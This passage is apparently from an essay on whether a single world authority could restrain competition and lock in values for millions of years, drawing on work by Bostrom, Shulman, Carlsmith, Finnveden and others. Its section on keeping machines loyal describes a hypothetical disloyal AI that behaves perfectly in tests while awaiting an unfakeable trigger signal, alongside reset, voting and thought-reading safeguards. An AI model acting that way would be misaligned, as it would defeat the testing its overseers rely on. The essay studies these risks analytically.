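The engineer Colin McInnes called such a boundary the "light cage". *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) reports that he also found a radius of 300 light years for growth of 1%, but a time of 8,000 years. The radius is the same because it depends only on the growth rate. The times differ because McInnes began with a sphere the size of the Earth instead of present energy use. His starting point is far smaller relative to the final sphere, but this less than doubles the time available.

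Life inside the cage would get worse quickly. A thousand years after reaching it, a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would have about 81 times as much space. If its population kept growing by 1% a year, it would also have about 21,000 times as many people, each with roughly 1/260 of the space that people had when it reached the cage.

Better ships could not solve the problem either, because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomy paper, estimates that radio signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. Suppose people could travel to all of them instantly, each star shone as brightly as the Sun, and each person needed only the 100 watts or so that a human body runs on. A population of eight billion growing by 1% a year would still need all of that starlight after about 8,300 years.

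Unless something limits reproduction, each person's share of resources falls towards the minimum needed to survive. Even the wisest ruler could not change this. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), McInnes expected either the collapse of society or a coordinated, voluntary limit on growth. If everyone kept to such a limit and punished those who broke it, they might count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even without a ruler.

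Population growth might also stop without any rule limiting it. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) gives dates between 2900 and 3400 for when colonists would have to move at the speed of light, but notes that some models have population growth falling to about zero by 2100. If it stays there, people can spread through the galaxy as slowly as they like. A singleton could therefore limit growth without limiting travel, since a population of constant size could still settle a thousand worlds if people were willing to live far apart.

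A singleton would have to stop every lineage from growing. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post on Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, argues that futures without reproductive competition are unstable, because once one lineage starts to grow exponentially, everyone has to compete with it for resources, even those who don't want to reproduce. The post adds that this competition could be friendly, and might even favour artistic taste or kindness.

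Like other arguments from selection, this one is stronger for minds that copy themselves exactly than for humans. In either case, a limit on growth wouldn't burden people who didn't want to grow, and it would protect them from the few who did.

### Minds that copy themselves

According to Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), minds that run on computers might run short of room within a small part of a human lifetime, while human populations would take centuries. Wages could then fall to the cost of running a machine, which might be too little for a human to live on. A government could support humans out of taxes, but if it also supported the new minds, claims on its budget would become "effectively insatiable" as their numbers grew.

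In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a later list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that a universal safety net would need rules on reproduction in the short run. If all parents were human, such rules would be needed only in the very long run. They also want rules to stop firms and states from creating minds that would have bad lives, since a firm may lack a parent's concern for a child.

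Democracy has the same problem. If someone could mass-produce minds that reliably supported a cause, whoever owned the most computers could win every election. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to regulate the creation of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote.

Even a kind and fair singleton might displace humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If the singleton valued those lives equally, it would have a strong reason to favour the digital minds when energy is scarce, because the same energy would support 120 times as much life. If it acted on that reason consistently, it could leave humans with almost nothing, even without competition. To protect humans without treating digital minds as inferior, the singleton would have to limit how many of those minds anyone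 creates.

### What Carlsmith thinks might have to be restricted

Because power-maximisers have no reason to accept a bargain, Carlsmith thinks the usual answer is to stop anyone from creating them, or to stop them from growing strong enough to matter. He suggests a society might have to ban making such agents and enforce limits on reproduction, technical progress, military build-up and expansion into space.

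A ban on power-maximising agents is hard to write because the trait comes in degrees. Carlsmith observes that many people already value money or status for its own sake. A law against that motive would cover many company directors, and officials would have to know people's motives to enforce it. They could collect a levy on growth without knowing motives, since a miser and a philanthropist whose fortunes grow equally fast would pay the same. But a levy might not stop an agent willing to live badly for a thousand years to save up for a war, so the authority would probably want some control over which minds people build.

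Expansion into space is a problem mainly because of distance. If a colony 300 light years away began to break the rules, the news would take 300 years to reach Earth, and a ship sent in response would take at least another 300 years to arrive. Over those 600 years, a group that grew one percentage point faster than its neighbours would increase its wealth relative to theirs more than 300-fold. The singleton would have to send enforcers with every colony or keep people at home. With reliable enforcers on board, people could settle as far away as they wanted.

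Limiting arms is safe only if there is no outside enemy. After the talk where Carlsmith gave his list, a questioner asked what would happen if a civilisation restrained itself and then met aliens who had not. Carlsmith agreed that it could lose or get caught in an arms race. He guesses that life is so rare that there may be nobody within reach. A cautious singleton might still keep a large army, which its own citizens would have to live with.

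Technical progress is perhaps the hardest thing to limit. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to speed up invention, including inventions that put the means of global destruction within many people's reach. They want institutions that can regulate dangerous AI research early on, if not before the transition begins. Suppose a billion people each owned a weapon that could end civilisation, and each had a one in a billion chance of using it in a given year. The chance that nobody used one would be only about 37% that year, and less than one in ten thousand over ten years. Almost everyone would be harmless, so asking people to behave better would achieve very little, and the singleton would have to keep the weapon from nearly all of them.

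A ban on all research would prevent that, but it would also end most scientific discovery, which many people consider part of a good life. Carlsmith counts an end to learning and experiment among the risks of an authority restraining competition. A narrower ban would leave most science alone, but someone would have to judge which experiments were dangerous before anyone knew the results.

Enforcing even one ban may take enormous power. Yudkowsky once gave burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on, as an example of the kind of act that could stop everyone else from building a deadly AI. He added that he didn't recommend this and that it slightly overstated the power required. Carlsmith responds by asking what else someone with that much power could do. People who agreed to a few prohibitions might find they had created an authority strong enough to enforce many more.

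### Cruelty inside computers

Some limits would have nothing to do with competition. Sadists, for example, are not especially good at gaining power, but a singleton that protected human values could hardly let them torture people.

If digital minds can suffer, stopping cruelty would require a kind of supervision no state has now. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison, mistreat or kill such minds inside a single computer without anyone else knowing. They conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run a digital mind, including by monitoring privately owned computers. An AI might also create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them there, so the rules might have to cover an AI's private thoughts.

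Bostrom and Shulman suggest protecting privacy with a digital inspector. It would have full access to a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. Its code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. This would be much less intrusive than a human official reading people's letters. People would still depend on whoever decided what counted as a crime. Bostrom and Shulman also concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

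Carlsmith finds this way of thinking frightening. He compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who heard a prophecy that his children would overthrow him and ate them as they were born. Only Zeus escaped. A society that restrains new kinds of beings before they become powerful is doing something similar, and it may be wrong about which of them were dangerous. But Zeus did overthrow his father, as the prophecy foretold, so a ruler who spared every child for fear of acting like Cronus would also be taking a real risk.

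Carlsmith concludes that, despite the many risks, the best futures would require a good deal of preventing and constraining competition, at least competition involving power-maximisers. He doesn't say that every item on his list is necessary. For instance, if stars turn out to be easy to defend, a singleton could drop many of its limits on expansion and arms.

### How much would a few rules leave alone?

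Defenders of a singleton can reply that the listed limits are less restrictive than they look. Few people want to build a private army or convert galaxies into spaceships, so an authority could forbid such things and leave almost every human aim untouched. One of Carlsmith's questioners proposed, roughly, letting people value whatever they like as long as nobody values growth for its own sake. Carlsmith answered that this would help if power-maximisers were the only serious problem, but that someone would first have to check the other ways good values might lose.

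The amount of available energy supports the defenders' case. Nachtrieb and Smith put the Sun's output at 12 × 10^15 exajoules a year, while humanity now uses 633. If people could capture all of that sunlight, a limit on reproduction that held the population at ten billion would leave each person with about 1,900 times as much energy as the whole world uses today. They would have to use most of it away from Earth, because the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable. Friendship, music, gardening and most kinds of scholarship would fit comfortably within this energy budget.

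Limits on reproduction would weigh more heavily on people who lived much longer than we do. If ten billion people each lived for a thousand years, a stable population would have room for ten million births a year, compared with about 130 million today. A couple could still have two children, but only two in a thousand years. If nobody ever died, children could be born only as new territory became available. Anyone who cared more about raising children than about a very long life might reasonably prefer different rules.

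A singleton would have to rule out other aims altogether for as long as it lasted. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible could not have them, and a group could not found a colony beyond the reach of any government. These are human ambitions too, though they are less common than wanting a family and a quiet life.

Wealth and good government can't remove every limit either. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* mentions two that would remain even if technology could turn a mountain into sweets. Only one person can come first in a race, and nobody can control other people without taking away some of their freedom.

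Bostrom's definition already rules out the strong claim, and the need to limit growth gives another reason to reject it. The weak claim still holds if the authority can enforce its limits without interfering much in ordinary life. This seems possible for limits on large-scale growth. A project that uses vast amounts of energy gives off waste heat as infrared light, which astronomers already search for when looking for distant civilisations. Inspectors could therefore notice a secret attempt to settle a star system without looking inside anyone's home. They couldn't detect a small, deadly weapon or a tortured digital mind this way. Preventing those harms would require much closer inspection, whether under a singleton or in a multipolar world.

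## Could a singleton keep its values unchanged for a very long time?

An authority that taxes growth or forbids torture protects human values only as long as it wants to. If its aims shift after a few centuries, its inspectors will enforce the new aims just as well. Bostrom suggested that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanent, but mind control would leave nobody free. A loyal staff whose aims never change could also keep a singleton stable. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case for this.

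"AGI and Lock-in" argues that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The institution would have to preserve a detailed record of its values without losing anything, get AI systems to act faithfully on that record, and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting the work. The paper doesn't predict that anyone will do this, and it says some versions would be catastrophic.

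### How reliable would it have to be?

Suppose that in any given year a singleton has a chance p of losing either its power or its values. Its chance of lasting n years is then (1 − p)^n. For an even chance of lasting a million years,

p = ln 2 / 10^6 ≈ 7 × 10^−7,

so the yearly risk has to stay below about 7 in 10 million. A regime with an even chance of lasting a century runs a yearly risk of about 0.7%, which is ten thousand times too high. Even nature is too dangerous at present. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending human civilisation this century. If that risk never changed, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years of asteroids and volcanoes, before anyone had considered politics.

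The risk could fall as the singleton learned from its mistakes. In a footnote in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, MacAskill works out that an institution has some chance of lasting forever only if its risks, summed over all future time, come to a finite total. If the risk were 10% in the first century and halved every century after that, the institution would have about an 81% chance of never failing. If the risk were instead 10% divided by the number of the century, so 5% in the second and 1% in the tenth, the institution would be certain to fail eventually, but it would still have better than a one in three chance of reaching a million years. Halving the risk forever would be hard, because some dangers, such as hostile aliens, don't shrink as an institution gets better at its job.

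### Why earlier regimes fell

No government has come close to this standard. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues think such failures are weak evidence about the future, because AGI could remove most of their causes.

A world government would have no foreign countries to invade it or make it look bad by comparison. Foreigners conquered many past regimes, and other regimes changed because of what they learned from abroad. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

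New technology has also favoured new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Rebels have often needed the army to join them or at least stand aside, but an army of loyal machines would do neither.

This shows that the usual causes of collapse could disappear. It can't rule out new ones, since nobody has ever run an institution staffed by AI.

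### Recording values in full

Writing preserves values poorly because later readers can't question the people who wrote it. Readers of the Bible, for example, can't ask what its writers would have thought about a technology invented last year. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing values in minds instead. If engineers could copy a human brain into a computer, later generations could question the copy. If they couldn't, an AGI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders and serve as a record of what they meant. The values could include a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, or a rule that people must make all major decisions democratically.

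A stored mind is a long string of bits, and stray radiation sometimes flips a bit in computer memory. These errors can be corrected by storing each bit several times, comparing the copies regularly, and resetting any that disagree with the majority. In an online discussion of the work by Finnveden and colleagues, a reader asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden used a failure rate for ordinary memory of about 1.5 × 10^−11 per bit per day and assumed the copies were compared once a day.

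With a single copy, any bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. With three copies, an error gets through only if two copies of the same bit flip on the same day, but a petabyte has so many bits that about two million would still go wrong. With five copies, there is a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte survives without error.

An earthquake or a careless technician can destroy all five copies at once, so Finnveden would also keep the data at five sites. If each site had a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, and someone restored the data within a day, there would be a 99.96% chance that the five sites never all lost their data at the same time in a billion years. The whole scheme takes 25 times the original storage, which would be a heavy burden for everything a civilisation ever computed but a small one for a few crucial files, such as the minds of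 the main decision-makers.

The same method protects calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the most common answer becomes the input to the next. Each extra machine cuts the error rate by a large factor, so even a very long calculation needs only a modest number of machines per step.

This depends on errors being independent. If a fault in the copying software corrupted most copies in the same way, the system would overwrite the correct copies with the corrupted version. Finnveden and colleagues consider the preservation of information one of the solid parts of their case, and that seems fair for random damage.

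### Getting machines to follow the record

Finnveden and colleagues are less certain that AI systems would act on the record faithfully. Their argument assumes aligned AGI, meaning AGI that competently pursues the goals its makers intended and never deliberately works against them. They wrote in 2022 that nobody yet knew how to build it. But a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than a company racing its competitors. It would need only human-level systems, and it could ban rival systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to make its own safe. If nobody solves even this easier problem, they expect misaligned AI systems to rule the world, so ordinary politics wouldn't return.

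An AI that starts out loyal may not stay loyal, because it has to keep learning. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so a new experience can shift them. AGI's values may turn out to be similar. If its goals were instead stored in a separate file, the institution could simply protect the file.

One safeguard is to start a fresh copy of the founding AI whenever a new kind of case comes up. The copy has had no chance to drift, and the institution tells it only what it needs to know to judge the case. Since the way someone explains a case can influence the verdict, the institution could brief several copies differently and have them debate the case. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

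Waking an original for every decision would be slow, so specialised systems would do most of the work. Any system that didn't need a long memory could return to a well-tested state regularly, perhaps every night. A system working on one problem for years couldn't be reset this way, but supervisors who knew less about the problem could approve each result. They could still stop anything catastrophic, even if they didn't understand the system's every move.

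The institution could also put important questions to a vote. Suppose each of five judges has a 10% chance of getting a case wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of them are wrong is

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0086,

or less than 1%. That sounds good, but a singleton that settled one vital question a year this way would expect a wrong verdict about every 117 years. It would take 23 judges to push the chance of a wrong majority below the 7 in 10 million that an even chance of a million years requires.

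But voting doesn't correct errors that the judges share. If one case in a hundred contains an argument that fools every judge, the majority will be wrong in at least 1% of cases, no matter how many judges there are. Judges copied from the same mind would probably share many flaws.

The computer engineer Wei Dai gave an example in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*. A civilisation has fixed on producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs finds an argument for a new design of matter that supposedly yields twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AIs share a flaw in reasoning that makes them accept it, so they approve the design and fill the universe with something nobody wanted. Waking an original wouldn't help, because it would have the same flaw. Finnveden broadly agreed. He suggested having many different people and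 AIs check such arguments under varied conditions, and guessed that a competent civilisation with plenty of time would get things right.

Testing has a similar gap. The institution could put copies of an AI through thousands of simulated crises to see whether any betrayed it. But a disloyal AI might behave perfectly in every test while waiting for a signal that the testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody knows how to factorise. To catch it, inspectors would have to read its thoughts, or at least watch it closely whenever something unprecedented happened. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution willing to spend enough could probably make its AI systems' thoughts readable.

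They conclude that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but admit they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

### Staying in power

To show that such an institution could defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues assume that at some point it has uncontested military and economic dominance. They don't explain how it would gain that dominance.

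From that position, it could keep copies of everything it needed all over the Earth, so that only a worldwide disaster could destroy it. Large asteroids and eruptions threaten humans mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need. Machines running on nuclear power would not need sunlight, so natural disasters could threaten the singleton much less than they threaten humanity.

Rebels would have to act under observation. The most extreme option, short of replacing the population, is to assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times the output of the world economy. But computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade. If that continued, the annual cost would fall to $7 trillion in about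 8 to 26 years.

Finnveden and colleagues think much less control would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't yet control. With loyal machines doing all the essential work, it would have little reason to control what people thought or said. It could even let them change the system by voting while making revolution impossible. This is the best answer so far to the worry that a lasting singleton would have to control people's minds. The proposal's weak point may be computer security, since a single attack could do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

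Distant colonies could also stay loyal if settlers brought enforcers and an exact copy of the founding values with them. If two branches met again after a million years and disagreed about how to apply those values, they could settle it using a procedure fixed before they separated.

Even a stable singleton might meet a stronger alien civilisation, though probably not for billions of years. Usable energy will eventually run out, and something physicists haven't foreseen might happen to the universe. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. They are most confident about a few million years on Earth, because an institution could last that long without inventing anything new.

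### Other ways for values to last

MacAskill's Forethought essay adds several mechanisms that don't depend on a constitution with AI guardians.

One is immortality. He imagines that Stalin had copied his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with further copies. But even those copies might not stay loyal to one another. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly about oneself, so each copy would pursue its own happiness. The evidence on ageing is mixed. Caplan believes that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the futurist Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, apparently because most dictators lose power for other reasons.

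Parents and rulers might also design their successors. Children have never reliably inherited their parents' values, but people will choose the preferences of the AI systems they build, and might one day choose those of their biological children. MacAskill mentions the idea, often credited to Max Planck, that science advances when old scientists die and younger ones with better theories replace them. If morality advances the same way, a generation that designed its successors to agree with it could unintentionally end moral progress.

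People could also redesign themselves. A zealot might make himself so certain of a religion that no evidence could ever change his mind. More moderate people might face pressure to make similar changes, such as losing the ability to sympathize with a view their community finds abhorrent. Some changes would remove any motive to reverse them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep that desire.

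Finally, invention might end. At "technological maturity", society would have discovered essentially everything it could, so no new invention like the printing press would upset the established order. A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's short summary of his essay, argued that this alone would do much to keep values stable, because values change largely in response to changes in technology, the economy and the population. When those slow down, values should slow down too. That seems plausible, but values that changed a thousand times more slowly than today's could still change completely within a million years.

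MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For example, if there were only two possible futures, one wonderful and one worthless, and each now had a 50% chance, the expected variance would fall by a third if events this century moved the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction. So on his view a great deal may be decided soon, but most of the uncertainty will remain. The figure is his own judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events behind it will occur.

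Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a blog post on an earlier book by MacAskill, complains that he treats technology as the cause of lock-in and ignores institutions that keep a culture diverse. The complaint is reasonable, because the technology that could preserve one doctrine for a million years could also preserve a rule protecting dissent, and people's choice between them will depend on their politics.

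### A weak point in the case

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because it could settle the future for billions of years. But in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and called his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

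He says past rulers couldn't keep things as they were because they died, new generations replaced their subjects, they couldn't monitor everything, and droughts and other natural events upset their plans. Many modern governments also want to improve society rather than preserve it. Technology could weaken all of these sources of change. For instance, a government that ran its citizens' minds on its own computers could reset their whole world whenever something important changed.

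Competition between societies is the exception, because advanced governments could still attack one another. Karnofsky thinks it might end if one power pulled far ahead, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if space settlements proved easy to defend. Otherwise, competition could keep the world changing indefinitely, or produce the predictable future that Hanson expects, in which the hardest-working and most aggressive minds take over. So Karnofsky's doubts apply least to a singleton, which by definition has no rivals.

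Karnofsky also gives a reason to expect lock-in eventually. An open society can choose to close at any time, and may then never reopen. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of closing for good, its chance of still being open would be 37% after a thousand years and less than 1 in 20,000 after ten thousand. The argument works only if closing is permanent and the yearly chance doesn't shrink. An open society could reduce that chance by banning the steps that lead to closure, but the ban would also have to last. People may therefore need to lock in some institutions to prevent anyone from locking in everything else, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox."

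Karnofsky is far from confident about lock-in, but he thinks most of his argument would hold even without it. Humanity would, in his view, still have only this century to shape the handover to a world run by digital minds or AI.

Hanson doubts that immortality brings stability. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal yet often change their values, and that software doesn't age but "consistently rots". Firms and nations are a weaker example than software, because the people who run them have their own aims and can't be restarted from a backup. An old program stops working because the systems around it change, even if every bit of it is intact. A perfectly preserved constitution could fail in the same way, if its rules no longer helped its guardians govern a changed world.

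### What certainty would cost

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the surest way to prevent that failure is to stop the world from changing. A cautious institution could keep its AIs away from any line of thought that might shift their values. In the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy. It could also halt technological and social change, so that no case arose that the original values didn't clearly cover.

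Stopping technology too early would eventually be fatal, because the singleton would have no way to leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years. Stopping philosophy would do damage much sooner. Carlsmith counts adequate reflection on what is good among the things people fear losing to competition, so a singleton that banned such reflection to protect human values would itself destroy one of them.

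A singleton may not be able to stop philosophical reasoning without also stopping technological progress. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, Wei Dai pointed out that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, and doubted that anyone could build a filter that blocked all dangerous reasoning. Finnveden replied that an institution could manage by being "unreasonably conservative": most AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would touch anything that looked like ethics. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai thought the value lost through lock-in mattered more than its feasibility, because few people should want lock-in if the only method that worked threw away 99% of the universe's potential value.

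A more attractive plan is to design an institution that can change only through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, spends perhaps many centuries debating what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a thousand years of debate might make us lose good values that we hold by luck. MacAskill answered that moral progress isn't a random walk, because good arguments push people in the right direction, but he admitted that they are "a weak force, unfortunately".

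Openness of this kind reduces stability. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill cites him in Forethought's series in support of laws that lapse unless people renew them. Over a million years, a constitution on Jefferson's schedule would need renewing more than 52,000 times. Even if each generation had a 99.9% chance of renewing it, it would almost certainly be gone within a hundred thousand years. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million, each generation's chance of rejecting it would have to be about 1 in 76,000, which is so low that the vote would hardly be a choice.

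A singleton might have to choose among its own values. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that wants to keep its power, obey its population, and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology led the population to want a different system, the institution would have to give up one of these aims.

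## Would competition and decay return inside a singleton?

A singleton would have no outside rivals, but it would still need police, courts, laboratories and data centres, and the safeguards against drift work only if these parts keep serving the whole. Several writers expect them to stop doing so, either because they would start competing with one another or because the whole would become slack and corrupt with nobody outside to punish it for failing.

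### Unity without an enemy

Wolf Tivy, an editor at the magazine Palladium, argues that minds and states hold together only while they work against some outside resistance. In a superpower, the armed services, spy agencies, industries and big cities have their own politics, and Tivy thinks their practical interests would conflict even if they shared every ultimate value. A foreign threat forces them to cooperate. Without one, each tries to gain power over the others, and sometimes they fight. War then destroys any value that doesn't help someone win, so the selection pressure that the singleton had ended between states would return within it.

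Factions could also grow out of uncertainty. Suppose planners can't tell whether an economy built on heavy industry would last longer than one modelled on living ecosystems. Tivy thinks they may be unable to settle such a question without building both. Each system would then have its own land, resources and plans, and would get in the other's way.

Even a perfectly united singleton would face what Tivy calls "ontological instability". A value rests on assumptions about the world, and pursuing it changes the world. He thinks liberty was clear to eighteenth-century Americans but has become partly ambiguous, futile or harmful because of its own success. People deal with this by letting their values shift and hoping the new ones suit the new conditions, which a singleton that guards fixed values can't do.

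The example of liberty shows that old values need new interpretations, but not that the interpretations must go wrong. A shopkeeper's right to close on Sundays becomes unclear once the shop is a website, but someone who understood why people wanted the right could still make a reasonable decision about it.

A singleton can have factions and doesn't need to be fully united. In *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagined a galactic federation that tolerated a few rebels because they were too weak to threaten it. Tivy has good grounds for saying that no mind or state is completely unified, but plenty of governments function with quarrelling departments. To rule out singletons, he needs the stronger claim that partial unity collapses without an outside enemy, but his examples all come from a world in which every power has had rivals.

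### What the theorems rule out

Tivy also appeals to mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system can't define truth for its own sentences. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Tivy infers that no consistent system of calculation can fully model its own consequences. He takes this as a hint, though not a proof, that stable rational agency is impossible for mathematical reasons.

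Löb's theorem is the most important result here. For any statement φ, if a system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true", then it can prove φ itself.

An AI that acts only when it can prove an action is safe would have trouble building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Before approving the successor, it has to prove that anything the successor proves safe really is safe. But if it could prove that, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones. To avoid this, it must give the successor weaker axioms, and the successor must give its own successor weaker ones still. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes this problem, known as the "Löbian obstacle". A singleton that renewed its guardians this way would end up with guardians that could prove very little.

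Researchers have found ways around parts of the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two designs for an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid this.

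The obstacle also applies only to agents that require proof. An agent that weighs probabilities avoids it and loses little, because any proof about the physical world depends on assumed probabilities anyway, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out. Similarly, a police force can hire recruits without proof that they will be loyal. But a singleton meant to last a million years would need extraordinarily strong statistical grounds for trust.

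Tivy mentions that two AI systems might resolve their conflicts if each could read the other's code and prove that the other would cooperate. He says that attempts to build such systems run into the limits on self-reference. However, some of these systems work because of Löb's theorem.

In the earlier game, each of two countries does better by arming, whatever the other does. Two programs could play this game after reading each other's code. The simplest cooperative program disarms if the other program is an exact copy of itself and arms otherwise. Two copies therefore disarm, but if someone adds an irrelevant comment to one copy's code, both arm.

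*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows how to build programs without this weakness. One of them, FairBot, disarms if it can prove that its opponent will disarm. Let φ be the statement that two FairBots both disarm. If there were a proof of φ, each would find it and disarm, which would make φ true. This implication can itself be proved from the code, so by Löb's theorem φ is provable, and both programs disarm. Nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never disarms against a program that arms.

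*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents this as a simple application of Löb's theorem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the idea to programs with limited computing power.

A singleton's data centres might still come into conflict. Each would need to know that the code it had read was the code running, and real AI systems are far harder to reason about than FairBot. But the theorems can't explain why a lack of rivals should matter, because they hold in wartime as well as in peace. If they made unity impossible, no army could unite against an invader. Tivy himself thinks that minds and states do unite, at least roughly, when they have something to fight.

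He is more convincing when he says that nobody has solved the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an agent can't take its future self for granted, because that self is just another part of the world. The agent may also need a successor more intelligent than itself. Tivy reports that after about twenty years, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up looking for a design that provably keeps its values. That is good evidence that the problem is hard, but much weaker evidence that it has no solution.

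### The cost of faithful successors

Even without demanding proof, an agent has to spend effort on checking its successors, and this gives competition another way in.

Under the strategy-stealing assumption, good agents can copy the most competitive strategy, but they have to make sure that whoever inherits their power will still share their values. An agent that would accept any successor can skip these checks, so it can try new designs sooner, copy itself more freely, and send out colonies without worrying whether they will stay loyal. Many colonies have broken away from their parent countries, but some became so influential that they still spread the parent's language and customs.

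The same pressure could act on the departments of a singleton. Suppose a department that never checks its new AI systems grows by 10% a year, while a careful one grows by 9.5% because checking takes time. If they start at the same size, the careless department will be ten times as large as the careful one after about 500 years. Unchecked systems would then be doing most of the singleton's work, even though nobody had rebelled.

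Unlike rival countries, a singleton can carry out the checks itself and charge every department for them, so that no department gains by skipping them. It can also decide how large each department may grow, regardless of what it produces. As with the levy on growth, inspectors would have to find hidden systems quickly.

Careless agents are also at a disadvantage, because their descendants soon differ from them and don't carry on their values very well. Selection should therefore favour some middle degree of care that depends on conditions. Recklessness helps most where there is unclaimed territory, or technology too new for anyone to check properly. Selection for recklessness would be weak in a singleton that had filled its territory and stopped inventing, but strong in one that was still designing cleverer minds.

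### A staff of copies

An exact copy of a trusted mind needs much less checking. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a government could use emulations, which are human minds copied into computers. A "superorganism" is a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Its founders would test one mind thoroughly and save it. They could then staff an army, a police force and a civil service with billions of copies. Each copy would work briefly and then accept deletion, so that a fresh copy could replace it before its values changed.

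Shulman thinks some people alive today already have suitable attitudes. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A person with that view might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening out. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies of her carried on her projects.

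Competition would push emulations towards this arrangement. A firm could save a worker at her most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards, which might multiply her output severalfold. In a market where wages barely covered the cost of computing, workers who objected to deletion couldn't compete. War would have a similar effect. Because a superorganism could soon replace its dead with new copies, it might be willing to destroy an enemy in a surprise attack even if retaliation would kill 90% of its own population, a loss most people would call a disaster.

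Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could still form a singleton. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams of copies from both sides to look for treaty violations everywhere. The inspectors would send only short, public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them, and would regularly return to their saved state, so that none could carry secrets home. Other powers could join until the system covered the world.

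This is a good answer to Tivy's worry about factions. Armies and spy agencies quarrel partly because their members have careers, budgets and colleagues to protect, and a copy that exists for one afternoon has hardly any of these.

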